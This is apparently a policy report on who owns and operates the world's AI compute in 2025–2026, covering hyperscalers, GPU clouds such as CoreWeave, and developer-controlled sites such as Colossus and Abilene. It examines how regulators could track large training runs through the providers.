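The five hyperscalers' 71% share includes Meta, which has not been a traditional cloud seller. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, between 11% and 12% of a world total of roughly 20 million. It uses its chips to train and run its own AI models and to power the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The four cloud companies together held about 60%.

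Those four also use many of their own chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and some of that half runs Google's own models for business customers. Google has about 5 million H100e in total, so the other half is about 2.5 million, or 12% to 13% of world compute. Subtracting that from the 60% leaves about 47%, which still includes whatever Microsoft and Amazon use internally. By this rough count, the hyperscalers were renting out less than half of the world's AI compute from their own stock.

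This gap matters more for monitoring than the rise from 63% to 71%, because when a hyperscaler uses its own chips, a regulator has no outside customer's account to check.

### Which developers use the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute that five leading US developers use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips.

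| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

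The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a chip count based on the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, only about 6% lower than the capacity-based estimate.

The estimate for Anthropic relies largely on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI laboratories and the rest of the business.

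The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, assuming chips took three months to install after sale. On that assumption, the five used 38% of the total. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

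OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.9 million H100e of compute between them and owned almost none of it. The ownership data lists the chips they used under the cloud companies that rented them out, so the arrangement regulators had in mind in 2023 still describes these two developers well. The other three developers used 3.2 million H100e, most of which belonged to their own corporate groups. About half of the five developers' compute therefore had no independent company between the developer and the chips. The ranges are too wide to show whether the share was slightly more or less than half.

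Chips can change users without changing owners. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that xAI had built for its own use, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips. By the third quarter, SpaceX and xAI had 3% of the world's cloud revenue.

Use could also become more concentrated while ownership spreads out. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Epoch AI calculates that they would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This is an illustration of different growth rates, not a forecast. But if something similar happened, a regulator could learn about most AI compute by tracking two customers across their many providers.

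### The compute outside the five

The hyperscalers own a growing share of AI compute, but the amount they do not own is also growing. Google's 5 million H100e was about a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million. The 29% that the five did not own was about 5.8 million. If a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes 32,500 H100s, as estimated earlier, that is enough for roughly 180 clusters that could each complete such a run. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, it would be enough for about 1,800.

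Since the world's stock tripled during 2025, it must have been about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Even if companies outside the five still held 37% of that, as in early 2024, their share would have been about 2.5 million H100e, or 76 clusters. By the end of 2025, a regulator that monitored only the five would have covered a larger share of the world's stock, but the amount of compute it missed would have more than doubled in a year.

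Most of the 180 clusters do not exist as actual clusters. The 5.8 million H100e includes about 850,000 owned by CoreWeave and 550,000 owned by xAI, both of which a regulator could easily identify. It also includes Chinese holdings, which US or European reporting rules might not reach. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers officially bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, in addition to Huawei's chips. Smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025.

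The remaining chips are spread among GPU clouds, research laboratories and ordinary companies, including some in government-backed projects. Tesla reported training capacity of 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Many of these owners don't have enough chips in one place for a large training run. H100e measures only peak speed, so two clusters with the same rating can perform differently in training.

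Some of the chips were also not yet running. If chips start operating three months after sale, the 29% share amounts to about 4.6 million H100e rather than 5.8 million, enough for 143 clusters. If they take six months, it amounts to about 3.5 million, enough for 107. But a developer needs only one cluster to cross the threshold. Even if nine-tenths of the original 5.8 million were unsuitable, the rest would be enough for about 18 clusters.

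The five companies' share may have started to fall since these estimates. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its data center growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI put the five's share of Nvidia's data center sales at 53% for that quarter, down from around 60% earlier in 2025. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs to own directly, with a target of one gigawatt in 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, that Google would probably have owned otherwise.

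Gibson reports that Anthropic also committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Together, these commitments are about three times what all GPU clouds earned in 2025, though the two companies still have to build and finance much of the capacity. The five hyperscalers were also increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, so their share may not fall even as GPU clouds grow.

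## GPU clouds and the chain of companies behind one cluster

A GPU cloud usually finds a customer first, borrows against that customer's promise to pay, buys chips with the money and leases a building with enough electricity to run them. Several companies are therefore involved in each cluster, and each knows something different about it.

### From a customer contract to a running cluster

CoreWeave publishes the most detailed account of this business. In 2025, 98% of its revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it (*CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, a collection of extracts from the company's reports to US securities regulators). The contracts in force at the end of that year ran for about five years on average, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

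For its main equipment loans, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips and the customer contracts. Lenders advance money as the subsidiary buys servers, and can seize its assets if it defaults. Customer payments go first to running costs, fees and loan repayments, and CoreWeave can use what remains. The first of these loans, from 2023, cost CoreWeave about 15% a year. By March 2026 it could borrow $8.5 billion at a fixed rate of about 5.9%.

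CoreWeave had 43 data centers at the end of 2025, all in space leased or licensed from other companies. It does not control how those companies run the buildings, and it relies on them for some of the utility data it needs. It is only beginning to develop its own sites, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

This way of borrowing could help a regulator. A lender needs to know which chips secure its loan and who will pay to use them, so the loan documents should identify the cluster, its owner and its first customer.

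These contracts are also the place to look for large training runs, because a developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would almost certainly have to sign a large contract. The remaining 2% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, about $100 million, came from customers who rented on demand. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for about 50 million chip-hours in total, less than the roughly 70 million that a single 10^26 run takes. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a customer could conceivably spend without a long commitment.

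### The main GPU clouds and their smaller rivals

CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nscale all have roots in cryptocurrency mining. Lambda started by selling computers to AI researchers. Nebius is what remained of the parent company of Yandex, the Russian search engine, after the parent sold its Russian business in 2024.

| Company | Headquarters | Indication of size | Large customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Livingston, New Jersey | 1.5 gigawatts running in mid-2026 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic |
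| Nebius | Amsterdam | Aimed in late 2025 for 0.8 to 1 gigawatt connected by the end of 2026 | Microsoft, Meta |
| Nscale | London | Agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 Nvidia chips | Microsoft, Anthropic |
| Crusoe | San Francisco | Building 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas | Oracle, as tenant at Abilene |
| Lambda | California | Borrowed $917 million for chips in 2026 | Microsoft, Anthropic |

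These measures of size are not comparable, because a company may announce the power it has contracted for, connected or made available to working chips. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for 3.1 gigawatts but only about 0.85 gigawatts running. By mid-2026 it had 3.7 gigawatts contracted and 1.5 running, according to The Energy Mag. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026) gives its year-end target as 1.85 gigawatts running. A regulator that counted contracted power would greatly overstate what CoreWeave could train today.

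Other former cryptocurrency miners have entered the market in two ways. IREN, an Australian company, buys AI chips and rents them out, so it is a compute provider. Core Scientific, based in Texas, mainly supplies CoreWeave with powered buildings, and CoreWeave installs and runs the chips. IREN's and Core Scientific's sites can look much alike from outside, but only IREN has computing customers it could identify.

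Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let small data centers and individuals rent out their chips through a common website. The marketplace handles the renter's account and payment, while the machine's owner controls the hardware, so neither may have both the customer's identity and reliable readings from the machine. These scattered chips are unlikely to support a frontier training run because they lack a fast network between them, but they can run or slightly adjust finished models. For those uses, a regulator would do better to approach the marketplace than thousands of owners.

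### Who does what at Abilene

OpenAI and its partners call their program of very large data centers Stargate. At its first site, in Abilene, Texas, Lancium provides the campus and its power connection. Crusoe develops the buildings, with money from the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings, supplies the Nvidia chips and runs them as part of its cloud, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle.

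The companies set out these roles in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with them, putting Oracle among the main owners of the chips OpenAI used that December.

| Part of the chain | Company at Abilene | What it would normally know | Report under the cloud proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Lancium | Electricity supplied to the campus | No |
| Building | Crusoe and its investors | The tenant, and each building's power and cooling | No, but could confirm the operator's figures |
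| Chips and daily operation | Oracle | Customer, number of chips, hours, network traffic | Yes |
| Resale | None | | A reseller would have to identify its own customers |
| Use | OpenAI | The model, its data and the compute for each run | Yes, under separate duties on developers |

Crusoe also runs a GPU cloud, but at Abilene it is a landlord. If a rule required "GPU clouds" to report on all their sites, Crusoe would have to report on work at Abilene that it cannot observe. The reporting duty has to depend on the company's role at each site, so a regulator needs a list of clusters as well as a list of companies.

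The landlord's information would still be useful. Crusoe designed each of the eight buildings to hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. At about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, a full building would draw around 110 megawatts. If Oracle reported that only half the chips were in place but the meter showed 110 megawatts, the regulator would have reason to question the report.

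One building with 50,000 Blackwell GPUs could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks at 40% utilization. Each of these GPUs is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. Lancium and Crusoe would notice heavy electricity use throughout, but could not reliably tell the training run from a busy chatbot.

### When Microsoft rents chips and resells them

The chain at Abilene is fairly simple because the company that runs the chips deals directly with the developer. Elsewhere, Microsoft is often an intermediary between the two. It provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and has also signed large contracts with Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and IREN.

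CoreWeave can easily verify that its customer is Microsoft, but this doesn't show who is using the chips. Microsoft might be running its own models, supplying OpenAI or renting the machines to another business. CoreWeave could report the full chip-hours accurately, and the regulator could still be wrong about who used them.

OpenAI is also a direct customer of CoreWeave, which further complicates CoreWeave's records. In March 2025 it committed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion through October 2030, and it later committed up to $6.5 billion more. Any CoreWeave chips that OpenAI uses through Microsoft would appear in Microsoft's account, so CoreWeave's total for OpenAI could be too low even if every entry were correct.

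Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s from Microsoft for 90 days, half of them in Microsoft's data centers and half in CoreWeave's. At 40% utilization, each half performs about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. CoreWeave sees an amount below the 10^26 threshold and attributes it to Microsoft. Microsoft sees both halves, which total 1.23 × 10^26. If the regulator adds the two companies' reports, it counts CoreWeave's half twice and gets 1.85 × 10^26.

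The simplest solution is to make the company that deals with the final user responsible for identifying that user and reporting its total. The operator further up the chain would report only which chips it had passed on, to whom and for how long. The regulator could then match the two reports and find any chips that neither company had assigned to a user. Without the operator's report, the regulator would have to trust Microsoft to include every machine it had leased.

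Enforcement would also depend on Microsoft. CoreWeave could cut off the machines Microsoft leases, but it might not know which ones the customer under investigation was using. Shutting them all down could interrupt the work of many unrelated businesses.

If all of these companies kept such records, resale would reduce the regulator's work. Microsoft could report on end users at several GPU clouds in a single filing, and it probably has more experience checking customers than a young company does. The danger is a chain of several resellers in which each company identifies only the next one. Banks have a similar problem when they hold accounts for other banks, whose customers they may never meet.

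Although Meta mostly uses its own chips, it committed in September 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to about $14.2 billion for computing through 2031. A regulator could compare Meta's statements about that computing with CoreWeave's records.

### How well equipped GPU clouds are to monitor customers

CoreWeave's engineering systems already collect much of the technical information a report would need. Its Mission Control software tracks GPUs, networks and storage in real time and keeps a history of who had access to them. CoreWeave rents out bare-metal machines, but it also offers managed software that assigns jobs to them, and it uses separate processors to keep its customers' work apart. How much it can see of a job therefore depends on which software the customer uses, and falls somewhere between the bare-metal rental and the managed service described earlier.

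In 2025 CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose software AI developers use to record the progress of their training runs. CoreWeave may therefore hold much better evidence of some customers' training than any power meter provides. Developers would have good reason to object if CoreWeave passed that evidence to a government, and they could move their records to another product. Still, the purchase shows that a provider's technical access depends partly on what other services it sells.

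It is less clear whether CoreWeave has the staff to turn these readings into reliable reports. It had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many worked on compliance. The company said it maintained programs to follow export controls and other rules, and that complying with government regulation had not yet been a material cost. Mandatory checks on final users would be a new expense.

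Its financial controls had serious weaknesses. At the end of 2025, management reported too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations, poor separation of duties, and inadequate controls over the computer systems used for financial reporting. A compute report would naturally be based on billing data, so a regulator would want to know whether the same weaknesses affected that data. These findings don't mean that the company's customer checks were poor.

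Acceptable-use policies are of limited help to regulators. They typically forbid illegal activity and attacks on other systems, which gives a cloud company grounds to close an account, but they don't normally require customers to announce a large training run or explain what a model can do. Export-control checks come closer to what the cloud proposals need because they require a provider to know who its customers are and where they are, but they don't measure training compute.

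The first step is much easier because CoreWeave depends on a few customers. CoreWeave and its lenders have strong financial reasons to investigate a company that promises to pay billions of dollars. A regulator could start with the few contracts that cover most of the capacity and leave small accounts until later.

The same dependence makes a GPU cloud a less independent source of information about its customers. In 2025 CoreWeave could not have cut off Microsoft without risking two-thirds of its revenue. Suspending a customer could also stop the payments that service a loan, unless the contract required the customer to keep paying during an investigation. This concentration may be easing, since CoreWeave said no customer made up more than 35% of its contracted future revenue at the end of the year, compared with 85% at the start.

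Ownership adds to the conflict. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to receive $350 million of CoreWeave stock, and Nvidia owned close to 13% of the company in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A finding that led CoreWeave to suspend a major customer could therefore hurt its chip supplier as well as its lenders. Both relationships are reasons to check CoreWeave's figures against evidence from a landlord or another party, though neither shows that the company would file a false report.

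### Debt and planned listings

CoreWeave has borrowed so much to grow that investors began to worry in late 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company's revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter, 168% more than a year earlier. Its interest costs of $846 million were about four times the $207 million it earned from operations, and its net loss was $709 million. Its debt more than doubled in nine months, from $21.6 billion to about $46.9 billion.

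CoreWeave also had $132.5 billion in contracted future revenue. It has to build the capacity before it can collect that money, and it expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, against revenue of just over $13 billion. Gibson quotes an analyst at GlobalData who warned that if lenders pulled back, GPU clouds might be unable to deliver what they had sold.

Lenders became more cautious in October. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a level that investors usually associate with financial distress, according to 卜 in *马斯克预警：200多家AI云厂商面临清洗*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. CoreWeave and Nebius shares each fell more than 30% in a month, and IREN's fell more than 40%. Nebius borrowed from Citi for just 364 days while it waited for better conditions in the market for riskier bonds, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026).

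In *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*, Woollacott (2026) reported Musk's argument that AI computing companies needed income from other businesses to survive. Musk expected some of the more than 200 GPU clouds to survive, "but not many". He had an interest in this forecast, because SpaceX, which he runs, competes with them by renting out computing and had just raised $40 billion for GPUs. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that demand was very strong but the industry lacked capital. Nvidia also has an interest, because it supplies these companies and has invested in several of them.

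A GPU cloud can have more orders than it can fill and still run out of money before its customers start paying. CoreWeave has responded by asking customers to pay earlier. It received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). It expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. It also said that, at current interest rates, the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027. Early talks on a new loan backed by customer contracts pointed to a rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its riskier bonds.

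A shift to customer funding has mixed effects on monitoring. A customer that pays billions in advance is even easier to identify, but CoreWeave has another reason to avoid a dispute with it. Small developers can't pay that much in advance, so more of the industry's capacity may go to the few customers that can.

Nscale and Lambda plan to raise money by listing their shares. Nscale filed in September 2026, after signing a contract with Anthropic (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). Lambda was seeking up to $3 billion before a listing planned for 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*). GlobalData expects successful listings to make funding easier for other GPU clouds and failed ones to speed up consolidation.

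Listings would also give regulators more public information. Much of what outsiders know about CoreWeave's customers, debts and weak controls comes from the reports it must file as a listed company. These reports identify only the biggest customers and don't break down use by training run, but they would give a regulator a starting point, which it lacks for most private GPU clouds.

### Mergers and failures

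If Gartner's forecast of consolidation by 2030 applied evenly, no more than about 17 of the 84 GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis rated would stay independent. That is much closer to the small group that the original proposals expected. But the 125 companies that SemiAnalysis tracked but did not rate together held only 5% of the market. If most of the mergers are among these companies, the number of companies could fall sharply while coverage of the large clusters barely changes.

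A merger can also remove an independent source of information. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025, but the latter's shareholders rejected the deal. If it had gone through, CoreWeave would have gained a landlord's direct control of power and buildings, and the regulator would have lost an outside company whose electricity readings it could use to check CoreWeave's reports.

Who buys a GPU cloud's sites also matters to regulators. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects financially strong companies that own power to buy sites from indebted GPU clouds at a discount. He thinks most of the value will be in buildings with working grid connections, because GPUs lose value faster than their owners repay the loans. The rental price of an H100 on short-term markets fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Long contracts protect a GPU cloud from such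 falls only until they end and it needs new customers. If hyperscalers buy the sites, more chips will come under operators that regulators already know. If AI developers buy them for their own use, regulators may no longer have an outside provider to work through.

Because CoreWeave puts chips and contracts into separate subsidiaries, a lender could take over a subsidiary and keep the cluster running for the same customer. The lender would have to find a new operator or pay the old one to stay. The company legally responsible for reporting the customer's work could change overnight, even if the customer noticed little difference.

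If no buyer wants the whole cluster, the lender can sell the servers in smaller lots. A failed company's 30,000 chips could then be split among dozens of owners with a few hundred each. That would reduce the risk of a single large training run, but it would make the chips much harder to trace, and some buyers could combine them with machines they already had.

The lender's claim covers the subsidiary's assets, but customer files, access logs and monitoring software may belong to the parent company. A bankruptcy could therefore leave one company with the chips and another with the records of their past use, or leave no one with a reason to preserve those records. Reporting rules would need to require a failing provider to give its records to the new operator or a designated custodian before anyone could move or resell the machines.

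## Data centers that AI developers build for themselves

An AI developer that runs its own chips has no outside provider that bills it for computing or could report it or cut it off. Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers: securing models, keeping records, verifying developers' statements and enforcing rules. A developer can do the first two for itself, but it can't independently verify its own statements and is unlikely to shut down its own training run.

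A developer that runs its own data center gets no cloud bill, but it still keeps usage records. Teams inside a large developer compete for chips, so its scheduling software has to log which team had which machines and for how long. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it trained on its own cluster in 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The same chip-hours at full speed would give 1.1 × 10^26, so the figures agree if the chips averaged about 35% of their peak, which is believable. A regulator could run this check on any developer. But every number in it came from Meta, and a company that wanted to hide a training run would publish nothing about it.

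### Who keeps the records

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of the chips they use and run them in-house. A utility knows how much electricity a site draws and a supplier knows how many chips it delivered, but only the developer knows which jobs ran. Google is a partial exception because half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and customer accounts would reveal something about that half.

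Anthropic has partners build sites to order. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion investment in data centers "custom built for Anthropic" with Fluidstack, a GPU cloud, beginning in Texas and New York. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies five of these sites, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows money, builds and owns the data center, and leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. At Lake Mariner in New York, for example, the developer is TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner. Fluidstack rents the buildings there for an initial ten years, and Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack stops paying.

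The chips have a different owner, AI XPV Platform, which was set up to buy them and lease them to Anthropic for five years. It is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.

It is less clear who runs the machines. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, thinks Fluidstack installs and operates the chips, networks and storage, but marks this with a question mark. If so, Fluidstack would have the machine logs and Anthropic the records of individual jobs.

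Fluidstack could then provide outside evidence of Anthropic's computing, though weaker evidence than an ordinary cloud company could provide. Anthropic leases the chips from someone else and has the sites to itself, so Fluidstack has little need to count chip-hours for billing. Its contracts would show the most computing Anthropic could have done there, but it could show how much Anthropic actually did only if it kept usage logs, which its business may not require.

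Meta found outside investors for Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana planned at more than two gigawatts. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. The venture's $27 billion budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, so Meta supplies the chips. Meta also manages construction and the property, and leases the whole campus for four years with options to extend.

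| Arrangement | Owner of the buildings | Owner of the chips | Daily operator | Who has usage records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house (Google) | Usually Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Built to order (Anthropic with Fluidstack) | Project companies | AI XPV Platform, for the TPUs | Probably Fluidstack | Fluidstack for machines, Anthropic for jobs |
| Jointly financed (Hyperion) | Venture owned 80% by Blue Owl's funds | Meta | Meta | Meta |

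For monitoring purposes, Hyperion is an in-house site, because Blue Owl's investors need to know that Meta will pay the rent but have no obvious reason to ask what it trains. Outside financing may still produce useful paperwork about a site's size and cost. Meta continues to raise outside money, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that it sold $12.55 billion of bonds for a project in west Texas.

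### Colossus

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built Colossus to train its Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reconstructs the site's growth from satellite images, permits and company statements. Work began in April 2024 at a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. By early September, the site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By July 2025, xAI had installed about 230,000 GPUs of three types, equivalent to 276,000 H100s. If all these GPUs could work on one job at 40% utilization, they would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 11 days.

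xAI owned the chips, ran them and trained its own models on them. For about 20 months, a rule that required cloud companies to report on their customers would have produced no reports about one of the largest AI clusters in the world. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, but the chips still had no outside user.

That changed on May 6, 2026, when Anthropic said it would use all of Colossus 1. The deal made SpaceX a compute provider to a direct competitor of Grok. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

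SpaceX had technical reasons to rent the site out. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations, whereas SpaceX's newer facilities use only Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These problems would matter less for inference, and TechInformed reported that Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits at the same time, but neither fact rules out training at the site.

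The deal soon grew beyond Colossus 1. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), described capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' later filings. In June, SpaceX put the total at about 325,000 GPUs. In October, Anthropic disclosed amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. Under the amended agreements, neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one or March 2027 on the other.

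SpaceX also agreed to rent compute to the developer Reflection AI for $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Epoch AI lists Google as another customer.

A reporting rule based on customers can leave out half a site, as Colossus II shows. SpaceX would have to report Anthropic's share of the chips but not the share SpaceX itself used for Grok 5. A better rule would require SpaceX to report the total number of chips at each site, divided between its own work and each customer's. The regulator could then compare the total with the site's electricity use.

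The rental fee is a poor substitute for that breakdown. Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying about $5.30 per GPU-hour. Someone who estimated the number of chips from the payments, using the H100 price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, would conclude that Anthropic was renting more than 850,000 H100s. Some of the difference is because many of the chips at Colossus II are faster than an H100, but no one could tell that from the payments alone.

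A provider that competes with its customer has less reason than a friendly cloud company to conceal the customer's training run, but it may try to learn too much about the work. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns in its listing documents that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business by supplying it. The same risk applies to SpaceX, and it gives Anthropic a reason to choose a rental that lets the provider see as little as possible.

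One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Suspending that customer would also be expensive for SpaceX, even though the two companies are rivals.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic own, and what they plan to own

Both companies still own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Colossus 1 cost an estimated $12.9 billion to build and equip. At the same cost per chip, $482 million would have bought the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, less than 1% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

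By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its new leases are part of Anthropic Direct, a program in which it leases chips itself and has partners run them in dedicated buildings. The first site opened in 2026. Forlini reports that the partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and that Anthropic expects the program to make up a growing share of its compute spending.

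*Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC will fund and own a group of new US sites and rent them to Anthropic. Anthropic will also lease a 401-megawatt TeraWulf campus in Kentucky for 20 years at a total cost of $19 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). The campus is due to begin operating in the second half of 2027.

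Anthropic's order for about a gigawatt of Google's TPUs now looks like a lease too. According to early accounts, Anthropic would own the chips directly, but AI XPV Platform will apparently hold the title. Epoch AI's ownership data is based more on control than on legal title, so it could still count the chips as Anthropic's.

Anthropic may end up owning its AMD chips. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that Anthropic agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's most powerful GPUs, which the companies hope to have running in 2027. For comparison, OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic and AMD have not decided which data centers will house the GPUs, and a financing company could still become the chips' legal owner, as with the TPUs.

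OpenAI plans to lead the design and financing of a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia, due to open in 2028. In earlier projects, such as Abilene, it left more of this work to partners. It also hopes to build a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio with up to $500 billion of debt, half of which Nvidia might guarantee. The Ohio site is a long way from operating. Neither plan settles who will own the chips.

AI developers will also keep renting from large clouds. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Some of its other plans could fall through. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classifies $213.8 billion of its commitments as ones that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side can terminate.

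So the two developers are gaining control of sites much faster than they are buying hardware. Control matters more than ownership for monitoring, because a developer can lease every chip and building it uses and still be the only company that knows what it ran.

### What developers' own reports can replace

The main objection to self-building is that it deprives regulators of an independent record of the developer's computing use. When a developer rents from a cloud company, the regulator can compare the developer's figures with the provider's, so a developer that understated a training run would have to persuade its provider to do the same. A developer with its own data center would only have to leave the run out of its report. It could also start a run without alerting anyone, because the chips are already installed and it doesn't need to place an order that a provider might question.

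A site that can train a frontier model is still hard to hide, because it is enormous, takes months or years to build and usually belongs to a well-known company. Outsiders have tracked Colossus 1 almost month by month, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) mapped Anthropic's compute commitments to estimate its carbon emissions. The companies that build such sites are also the ones whose models governments already want to examine, so a law can place duties on them as developers wherever their chips are. An unknown company trying to avoid attention would attract it by building a gigawatt data center.

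This reply is convincing about finding the sites but much less convincing about monitoring what happens inside them. Epoch AI saw no major changes at Colossus 1 between February and June 2026, although the entire site passed from xAI to Anthropic in that period, and it learned of the new user from Anthropic's announcement. The building would presumably have looked much the same if xAI had used those months for a secret training run.

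The gap isn't new either, since Google DeepMind has never relied on an outside cloud company for most of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's plans put at risk independent evidence about the other half of the leading developers' compute, which these two still rent. Some of that evidence will remain, because a landlord can report electricity use and a leasing company can report how many chips it supplied. At Fluidstack's sites, an operator may also have machine logs if a regulator requires it to keep them.

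A developer can report some information better than any cloud provider could. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX, as well as chips at Fluidstack's sites. Forlini describes software that Anthropic has built to distribute work among different chips and clouds. If Anthropic did the first stage of training on one company's chips and reinforcement learning on another's, each supplier might report a total below a threshold that the whole project had crossed. Only Anthropic could add up the totals correctly and separate training from inference. It could also report the model's size, training data and safety test results.

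Self-reporting can therefore replace much of the detail in a provider's report, and improve on it, but not the provider's ability to contradict the developer, raise an alarm when a customer orders a large cluster, or switch off the machines. Penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers would make lying riskier, but the regulator would still have no second set of figures to check against the developer's.

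Even honest companies tend to disclose only what a form requires. SpaceX and Anthropic both described their agreement to the same securities regulator, but none of SpaceX's filings after June named Anthropic. SpaceX's August report said only that either side could give notice after "a number of months". Readers could not confidently connect SpaceX's largest customer to Anthropic's payments until Bloomberg reported the customer's name. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a developer and every company that supplies its chips, buildings or power to identify the site and one another, and to report figures for the same dates.

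## Gulf and other government-backed clusters

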